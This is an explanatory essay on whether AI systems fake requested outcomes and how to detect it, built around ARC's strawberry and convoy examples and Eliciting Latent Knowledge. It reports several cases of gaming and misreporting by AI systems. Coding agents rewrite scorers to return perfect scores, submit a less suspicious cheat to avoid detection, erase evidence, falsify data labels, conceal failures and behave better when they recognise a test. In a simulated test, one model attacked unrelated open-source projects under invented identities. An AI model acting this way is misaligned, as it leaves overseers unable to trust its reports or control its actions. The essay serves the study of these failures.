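The robot experiments also tested softer selection, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but spreads its choices over several. The benefits were modest. With one type of prediction error, the robots completed 45.8% of tasks safely, compared with 44.5% when they always took the top-scoring candidate, and violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single setting was best for every type of error.

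A real planner might seriously consider only two or three plans, as a general might, rather than compare 100,000 finished ones. This makes it less likely to choose a plan that fools the judges, as long as the way it comes up with plans has little to do with fooling them. But if its developers trained it by rewarding approved plans, much of the search happened during training, and the two or three plans it considers may be the kind that past judges liked.

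### Can people check a decisive plan?

In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't catch every faking plan before approving it when the plan is for a pivotal act, one that would save the world. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI must know something they don't, if only that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore can't work out everything the sequence will do from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that no output of a very capable AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check first.

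Paul Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. Recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and testing a graphics chip or a quantum computer is easier than building one. Software is also easier to check than to write if the people checking it can use it, ask for clear explanations and have the programmer supply good tests.

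Several people disagreed with Christiano. One argued that in many fields the hardest part is knowing which questions to ask, so non-experts can't easily recognise expertise in others. Another mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the mistake. Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone, and subtle flaws are much more likely in something designed to deceive. Christiano replied that people could probably make hardware that looks useful but isn't, though this seemed much harder than making useful hardware. He added that if someone else explained what was wrong with it, recognising a good explanation would also be easier than designing the deceptive hardware.

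The disagreement has been hard to settle. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have answers that are easy to verify.

The convoy doesn't fit Christiano's best examples very well. An engineer can run a thousand tests on a chip and send it back if it fails. The army has one strawberry and one chance to deliver it, and people must approve the campaign before they have anything to test. Christiano is right that reading the 40,000 orders is much easier than devising a campaign that would win the war. But one commenter, who agreed that checking is much easier than producing, doubted that it is generally easy enough. A reader who misunderstands only a dozen of the orders may still approve a campaign that delivers the replica.

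Yudkowsky's argument doesn't fit perfectly either. He says people can't work out all the results of the plan, but the judge only needs to know one of them. Someone who knows nothing about air defence might still be able to follow a single crate from the cold store to the plate. Christiano's point about explanations also helps. If a second AI claimed that order 31,207 exchanges two labels, a person could look up that order and see where each crate goes next. This would take minutes rather than weeks, and the person wouldn't have to trust the second AI.

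This check works only if the swap is written in the orders and a person can understand it once someone points it out. It would not expose an unfamiliar vapour or a dishonest agent at the depot. Christiano's reply doesn't require people to be able to check every possible plan. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how often people would need to approve a plan they can't check. The convoy example can't show how often this would be necessary, because ARC designed the example to be hard to check.

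## Do present AI systems fake the outcomes they are asked for?

Some AI systems do fake the outcomes they are asked for, mostly on programming tasks where a score or a written report is checked instead of the work itself. But an early case that closely resembles the strawberry problem involved a robot and a camera.

### A hand in front of the camera (2017)

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The robot faked the grasp without tampering with the camera, which accurately showed a hand in a misleading position.

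The training method explains how this happened. Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips, lasting one or two seconds each, and chooses the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip. A second network, which controls the robot, learns to behave in ways that earn high scores. The person's choices are the only information about the task that either network gets.

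Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. The model then predicts

P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If people choose an apparent grasp over an obvious miss nine times out of ten, then by this formula the apparent grasp should score about 2.2 points more, because ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Now suppose one clip shows a real grasp and the other shows a hand that is merely in front of the object. If people can't tell the two apart and call it a tie, the formula fits best when *R*₁ = *R*₂, so the robot gets the same reward for both. Placing the hand in front of the object is also easier, since the fingers don't have to close around anything. A robot that is still learning will therefore get more reward on average by doing this, and training will make it do so more often, even if it has no information about the camera or the person judging the clips.

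The method allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random in 10% of comparisons. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a misleading camera angle pushes every answer in the same direction. Further comparisons probably wouldn't have focused on the pose either, because the method trains several reward models and shows people the clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Once all the models predict a high reward for a hand in front of the object, people would probably see few more clips of it.

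OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth and tell a real grasp from a pose that had looked the same on video. The repair was simple, but someone had to notice the trick first. That is fairly easy in a simulation, because a programmer can look up exactly where the hand and the object are.

### Cheating on programming tasks

More recent evidence comes mostly from coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision. Another program usually scores their work, for example by running tests on the code. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the intended task.

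METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw this in models from several developers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. So they cheated despite having the knowledge that Barnett attributed to GPT-4.

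Some models have also tried not to get caught. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's report of its tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists several cases of cheating. Twice the model changed the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. Twice more it used an unfair method, such as administrator access to the correct answers, after deliberating about the ethics. In another case it had a near-perfect submission that was obviously the result of cheating, so it handed in a less suspicious one and explicitly mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning. An AI might similarly give a replica strawberry a small bruise to help it pass inspection.

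Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports two further cases from METR's research. Testers told an internal OpenAI model to use a particular program. It did the job without the program, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited loopholes although its programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The news site The Decoder reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR didn't consider any of these values reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model.

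### Mistake or deception?

A false report of success is not always deliberate. Sally's robot might mistake a plastic berry for a real one, report a delivery without having looked at the plate, or know that the berry is plastic and lie about it. The report would read the same in all three cases.

Coding agents often mislead the people who read their reports, though they may not be trying to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that on tasks where an agent can't easily improve its result step by step, agents made critical errors, rationalised doing easier versions of the task, and overclaimed what they had accomplished.

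OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment that gives clearer evidence of intent. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave models a simulated research task about AI welfare in which they could falsify the data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 17 of 10,000. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and it falsified no labels. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 of those runs. The explanation may have made Astra more careful in general, but random mistakes should not disappear so completely. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

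Researchers often distinguish mistakes from deception by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI says that without this text, honest mistakes can be hard to tell from strategic misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. If this trend continues, people who find a false report may have no good way to tell whether it was a mistake or deception.

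### How often does it happen?

The measured rates of faking vary widely, partly because the tests count different things. OpenAI put shortcuts into the hardest problems of a hacking benchmark and counted how often a model attacked those shortcuts instead of solving the assigned problem. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives the share of models' summaries about code that were dishonest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) measured how often two later Claude models took a shortcut in a single trap task.

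The safety company Gray Swan runs a broader comparison, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts tampering with the scorer and other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

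| What the test counted | Higher rate | Lower rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with false data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.17% | OpenAI |
| Attacks on a planted shortcut | GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% | OpenAI |
| Dishonest summaries of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 65.2% | Claude Fable 5, 4.6% | Digital Applied |
| Shortcuts in one trap task | Claude Fable 5.1, 57% | Claude Fable 5.2, 34% | peralice |
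| Reward hacking in 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Faisal |

Most of these tests tempt the model to cheat, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. To estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given its coding agent and had each model redo the final turn, with another language model simulating the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Milder flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but also faults unrelated to how the model reports its work.

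So in everyday use an exaggerated report is much more likely than an elaborate fraud. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the most direct tests of false reporting. When OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI asked a question that required a web search but disabled the search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

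Newer models are not always more honest. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures in its coding work twice as often in OpenAI's tests, but does not say which model it was compared with. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Both findings can be true, because an agent can follow the rules while it works and still give a misleading account when it fails. Anthropic likewise described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false.

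### Models that recognise a test

A low rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because of signs that it is being tested. In peralice's trap task, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

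The same post describes how easily a false report can mislead the person checking it. Fable 5.2 had cheated in about 10% of runs across a larger set of traps, against about 30% for the next-best model. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The explanations gave certain numbers, but the code used slightly different ones that changed what the solution did.

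Developers see the same kind of awareness in their own tests. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being in a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed.

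A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being graded, or less carefully because its actions have no real consequences. OpenAI tried to check for this by leaving out every simulated task in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so those tasks do not explain its advantage. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

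### Judging a robot by its video

People can often tell whether a coding agent faked its outcome by reading the code, as peralice did. With a robot, they have only the plate and a video to check. A person can judge from the video whether the robot succeeded, or a program called a *success detector* can. The detector may be a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, such as "Is the strawberry on the plate?"

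Soft fruit makes the result harder to check, because a gripper that squeezes too tightly can crush the underside of the berry, where a camera above the plate won't show the damage. The same camera also has the depth problem from 2017, so a berry that has stuck to the gripper and hangs just above the plate may look as though it is resting there.

How far people can trust a detector's approval depends on the robot as well as the detector. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *t* the share of successes that the detector accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it also accepts. Then

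share of approved attempts that really failed = (1 − *s*)*f* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Suppose the detector accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. The robots in the 2026 experiments on choosing among several candidate actions completed about 45% of their tasks safely. At that success rate, about 11% of the approved attempts would be failures. With the same detector and a 90% success rate, only about 1% would be.

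Both results assume ordinary failures, such as dropping the berry or missing the plate. If developers train a robot on the detector's verdicts, it may learn to fail in ways that the detector accepts. Suppose the first robot learned a pose that passes 95% of the time, and used it in every attempt that would otherwise have failed. Then 55% of the approved attempts would be failures, the same share as among all attempts, so the detector's approval would no longer help people distinguish successes from failures. Even a high score on a benchmark of ordinary drops and misses would not rule out this problem. The benchmark would also need videos from robots trained against the detector.

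### From these cases to the convoy

The robot hand example shows that training on a judge's verdicts can produce fakes even when the learner is far too simple to understand the judge. Coding agents have since done small versions of most of what the two dishonest campaigns involve. They have written code that passes the tests without doing the job, which is like the replica, and have rewritten scorers or erased traces, which is like the false record.

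Astra came closer to a campaign in a simulated test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to its task. It invented identities to deceive the developers and made legitimate contributions to win their trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. An AI running a convoy would need similar patience to place a dishonest agent in the depot.

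Clear instructions helped a great deal in that test. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. People could also forbid the convoy's planner from deceiving the judge. But the Anthropic agent in Futurism's report cheated after its programmer had told it not to. A rule for a war would also be harder to write, because the army legitimately needs decoys and false logs.

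The rates in the table are falling, so developers might train this behaviour away before anyone has to trust an AI with something like the convoy. OpenAI's training penalises cheating when it comes up in other tasks, and Astra did not take the planted shortcuts, although OpenAI had not built training environments like them. The honesty it learned in other tasks seems to have carried over. However, training can only penalise the cheating that graders catch, and it rewards a fake that fools the grader, as it did with the robot hand.

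Measuring how often AI systems fake outcomes also requires catching the fakes. If graders find cheating in 0.8% of runs but catch only one case in ten, the true rate is 8%. People discovered all the cases above by reading code, logs or the model's reasoning, or by comparing the result with a known answer. ARC stipulates that in the convoy case humans would never notice, so a test that relied on them would record no cheating even if the AI never delivered the strawberry.

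## Can an AI be trained to say whether the strawberry is real?

An AI that fakes a strawberry may have information that would expose the fake. A model has to keep track of the swap in some form to predict that a webcam will still show a strawberry after someone replaces the real one with a wax one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from ARC, examines how to train a model to share such information with people who can't check it themselves.

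### Adding a reporter

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate all the vault's mechanical defences, so they leave that to an AI. As with the convoy, a planner searches for actions whose forecast looks good. It scores each forecast with a model that has learned to predict people's opinions.

If the AI closes a door on a robber, people can follow what happens. With a more complicated sequence of actions, they have only the forecast, which may look the same whether the defences worked or somebody replaced the diamond. ARC argues that the predictor must in some sense know which happened.

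ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. People can ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft happened. ARC thought extra sensors were sensible, but it didn't want safety to depend on adding them faster than an AI could learn to fool them.

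The same arrangement would work for the convoy. Before the first truck leaves, people ask the reporter whether there will be a real strawberry on Sally's plate.

Training the reporter requires questions whose answers people already know. ARC's first idea is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can understand everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. People label these cases and train the reporter on them, hoping it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things they can't follow.

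### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents. If the predictor stores what is at each position in the room, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the forecast video to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

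| On the plate | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry | Yes | Real | Real | Real |
| A fake | Yes | Fake | Fake | Fake |
| A strawberry | No, it looks like a fake | Real | Fake | None |
| A fake | No, it looks like a strawberry | Fake | Real | None |

The two reporters disagree only when people are wrong about what is on the plate, and in those cases people can't label the answers correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score in training.

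In the kitchen example, *J* was the function that turns a sensor report into the judge's verdict. The human simulator is essentially a copy of *J*, so a judge who asks it about the strawberry gets their own opinion back. The planner still has the same incentive as before, because a fake that would fool people also gets the answer "real" from the human simulator.

Mistaken labels, like the scarf in Yudkowsky's pedestal example, make matters worse. If people label 1,000 cases and mistake a good replica for a strawberry in five of them, the direct translator's answers differ from those five labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 1,000. Correcting the five labels only makes the two fit the data equally well again.

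### Helping people label harder cases

People could try to get labels for cases that an observer would misjudge. In one of ARC's proposals, a trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would call the diamond safe, and the operator's label would show that this answer was wrong.

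But the reporter could learn to simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would then match every label the operator could provide, but still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no human knows about.

ARC's next proposal gives people AI assistants that do research and explain their findings, so that people can understand and label harder cases. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. The predictor learns by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. ARC's counterexample is that learning about the world this way may take much less computation than doing research that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds in a certain way might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape.

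ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without a reporter. With so little extra computation, the assistants may be unable to explain everything the predictor has learned. The reporter can then simulate a person who has had all the help that this amount of computation allows. In the convoy, the assistants might teach the inspectors enough chemistry to recognise most harmful vapours, but the planner could choose one the assistants hadn't explained.

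Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They considered an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If a training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that says what the evaluator would believe. They also proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, every optimal agent will reproduce them.

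The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent, not how often this would happen. In practice, neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, as Harris, Corra and colleagues note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). If the direct translator were simpler than the human simulator, training could favour it even when both receive equally good feedback.

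### Penalising complicated or slow reporters

ARC considered strengthening that tendency with a penalty. Training would minimise

errors + *λ* × complexity,

where *λ* is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Since both reporters make no errors on correct labels, the simpler one wins. At first this seems to favour the direct translator. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about vaults and cameras, while the direct translator only has to find where the predictor stores one fact.

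The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. Suppose the human simulator needs a million parameters. Its size depends on how people think, so it stays the same whatever concepts the predictor uses. If the predictor has something like a strawberry variable, the direct translator might need only 10,000 parameters, and the penalty would select the direct translator. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, the direct translator needs rules for recognising molecules, cells and fruit, and for telling fruit from wax. If those rules take five million parameters, the penalty selects the human simulator.

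A penalty on computation time is more promising. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the evidence, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation. This advantage could grow as the predictor gets larger. But a predictor with ten trillion variables might spread the relevant information across a large share of them, and reading that many would be slow. If the questions people ask in training are easy to reason about, the human simulator could still be faster.

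Harder questions would slow the human simulator down, but they might also be too hard for the direct translator. If the answer depends on decoding an encrypted message, for example, the predictor probably can't work it out either. ARC couldn't rule out that some clever set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and it was more hopeful here than about its earlier counterexamples.

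### Does the method have to work in every case?

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a *worst-case* solution is a training method that gets an AI to report what it knows, no matter how training shapes its internal workings. ARC looks for one by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible situation, even if unlikely, in which it would fail.

The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. An AI that calls a wax strawberry real would count if its own predictions relied on the strawberry being wax, but a dispute over whether a smashed and rebuilt strawberry is still real would not count.

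ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the conditions a new method must handle. In one of them, a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and controls, so nothing people do afterwards can reveal the tampering. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat their method. According to Astral Codex Ten, the contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes worth $274,000 in total.

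Many people find this standard too strict. Astral Codex Ten warned readers that many of ARC's objections would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". Machine learning researchers told ARC that this kind of theoretical work gets too little feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. ARC found that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect either that training on easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones, or that people can rely on weaker AIs, whose tasks they can break into checkable pieces, until those AIs help find something better. If either is right, the possibility that a method would fail on a predictor that models the world as atoms is a poor reason to reject it.

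ARC conceded that the atomic predictor wasn't particularly realistic. But it thought a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another. It also argued that a reporter that fails with a simplified predictor is unlikely to do better with a messy real one. These are good reasons to look for a worst-case solution. But a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not how often, so it doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect methods.

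Soares thought ARC's assumptions were too favourable. If an AI suddenly became much more capable, a reporter that had learned to interpret its old concepts might not be able to interpret its new ones. A reporter that could would itself have to be very capable, and people would then need some way to ensure that it reported honestly.

In ARC's 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution existed at perhaps 50%. In April 2022, after about nine months of work, his colleague Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at about one in three. Xu thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle.

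### Training language models to confess

Language models already answer questions in English, so researchers can train the model itself to report honestly instead of adding a separate reporter. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct.

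They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. For example, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the trained model almost always admitted to having a hidden objective and almost never claimed one when there was none. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, but it was just as willing to carry out the hidden objective.

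This is good evidence that honesty about easy questions can carry over to harder ones. A human simulator would probably have denied having a hidden objective, since a separate AI monitor caught almost none of the hidden objectives. But the objectives were written in plain English in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had read. ARC expects a reporter to fail when it has to translate unfamiliar concepts, which this test didn't require.

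OpenAI has trained models to write *confessions*, reports in which a model lists what its answer should have done and whether it did so. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the model earns a separate reward for honesty in the confession and keeps any reward it got by cheating on the main task, so it loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

They argue that the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Let *p* be the chance that an honest confession convinces the judge, and *q* the chance that a false one does. Honesty earns more reward when *p* is greater than *q*. A programming model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns it more reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily show the judge how, which makes *p* high.

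In one experiment, Barak and colleagues asked a model for letters with a set number of words in each sentence and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the letters, but the accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%. The same judge graded the confessions, and it could confirm a miscount once the model had pointed it out.

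A confession would work well for some of the convoy's tricks. For example, if the planner admits that order 31,207 swaps two labels, a person can check the order. But a judge who doesn't know the chemistry can't confirm an admission that a vapour slowly replaces the fruit, and may find it less believable than a claim that the vapour preserves the strawberry. In that case, *q* is greater than *p*, and training rewards the planner for lying.

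Confessions also fail more often when a model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. And a model may answer people's questions without mentioning a problem they hadn't thought to ask about.

Harris and colleagues tried telling a model how reliable its judge was. The model had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. During training, the judge gave some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label showed how much. They then tested the model with the label for a judge that gave no such reward, which it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels.

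Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The test was also easier than ARC's problem, because some of the training judges still gave more reward for the truth than for agreement. Someone training a reporter to answer as if its judge couldn't be fooled by fake strawberries would have to know how easily the real judges are fooled.

### Can researchers do without correct labels?

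Another approach uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on labels it generates itself, chosen so that they all seem to reflect a single concept. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as a version trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

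But the single concept could be what people believe, which is also consistent and is what a human simulator would report. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods get distracted from the truth. They asked a model which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than two points.

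Canavan and colleagues also tested ARC's first idea, training on easy questions, and found it unreliable too. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These tests used a fairly small model and left out some kinds of training, so larger models may do better. But they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would rely on these methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

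To get around this, researchers plant secrets in models so that they know the right answers in advance. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides models that use a fact, such as a secret word, but deny knowing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has picked up in training. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they had planted, while an earlier tool missed some. It also reported behaviours that weren't there, though about half as many as the earlier tool did, so its descriptions still need checking.

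It is harder to run such a test when nobody planted the knowledge. *My unsupervised elicitation challenge* asked people to get Claude to do a piece of Ancient Greek homework correctly. A researcher at Redwood Research spent about $100 on attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and never got the right answer. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* reports that the newer Opus 4.7 solved it on the first attempt and that nothing else worked. Opus 4.6 may have known enough Greek and people failed to elicit it, or it may not have known enough. ELK covers only the first case, because it concerns knowledge that a model already has.

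Researchers still regard ELK as an open problem. Friedl and colleagues say they have made the problem precise but offer no solutions, and Canavan's team found no method that reliably handled any of its three challenges. Some researchers study the model's internal activity instead of training its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to describe this activity in ordinary language without human labels.

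Friedl and colleagues' formal definition of honesty assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so an honest answer is the value the AI considers most likely. If the convoy's predictor has no variable for "strawberry", the definition doesn't determine what an honest answer would be. ARC's later approach tries to avoid translating between the AI's variables and the developers' by examining why the predictor expects the camera to show a strawberry.

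## Can we test whether the strawberry appears for the normal reason?

A webcam normally shows a strawberry because there is a strawberry in front of it. ARC proposes finding this *normal reason* in the workings of the predictor, then checking whether the same reason explains the predictor's forecast for a new plan proposed by an AI. If it doesn't, people should suspect a fake or sensor tampering, even if they don't know how the trick works. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. By the end of 2022, it had become almost all of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

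### Explaining an ordinary forecast

The method begins with *trusted data*, cases simple enough for people to know that nobody tampered with anything. For the vault, ARC imagines a collection of cases in which the diamond appears to stay in place and really does. To forecast these cases well, a predictor has to arrange millions of pixels precisely into a picture of a diamond, make the views from different cameras agree, and keep the picture nearly the same from one moment to the next.

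ARC wants to explain this using only the predictor's parameters and inputs, without appealing to the fact that developers trained it to match reality. A simple predictor might contain a list of objects that stay put unless something moves them. A more detailed one might simulate light bouncing off atoms, in which case the picture is steady because the atoms of a diamond hardly move.

This explanation no longer applies if the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The atoms did change, and the picture is steady only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber takes over the cameras instead, light from the diamond no longer determines what they show. The explanation fails even for an atom-for-atom copy, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement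 behind. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond while it still appeared on camera for the normal reason. If somebody did, ARC thinks we might as well say that they hadn't stolen it.

In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu compared the method to quality control in a factory, where inspectors reject any widget whose measurements are far from average. A campaign that fakes a strawberry produces average measurements, so detecting it requires examining how the predictor arrives at them. An unfamiliar input need not cause an alarm, because an AI that has learned to add will use the same procedure on larger numbers than it saw in training.

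The explanation may be much too long for anyone to read. Christiano told a reader of ARC's post on gliders that people wouldn't need to understand it, although ARC's method does have to look at the model's internals.

### Why not ask for a proof?

ARC would settle for a *heuristic argument* that a detailed physical simulation keeps objects in place. A heuristic argument is an explanation that is weaker than a proof and that people can revise when they notice something new. ARC doesn't expect a proof because it would have to rule out every possible coincidence among an enormous number of interacting parts.

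Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build such arguments from a single default rule. If they know nothing about how two events are related, they treat them as independent:

P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*).

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs. When Christiano and his colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this calculation gives a good reason to expect it.

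New arguments can change the estimate. Every prime *x* above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Other connections lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise the original estimate by about 30%. Someone who noticed only the first connection would double the estimate and end up further from the corrected figure than when they started. So a sound argument can make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect any method to avoid this.

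Sometimes a revision overturns the conclusion. The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, until we account for the fact that one number in every such pair is even, which leaves only 2 and 3.

The rule also works for physical systems. Suppose someone places 15 balls at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table and sends each in a random direction at one metre per second. Nobody can calculate every collision for every starting arrangement. But if we treat the balls as independent, each has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on the left after 20 seconds, so there is a 50% chance that most of them are. ARC hopes to find a similar argument that strawberries in a simulated world usually stay strawberries.

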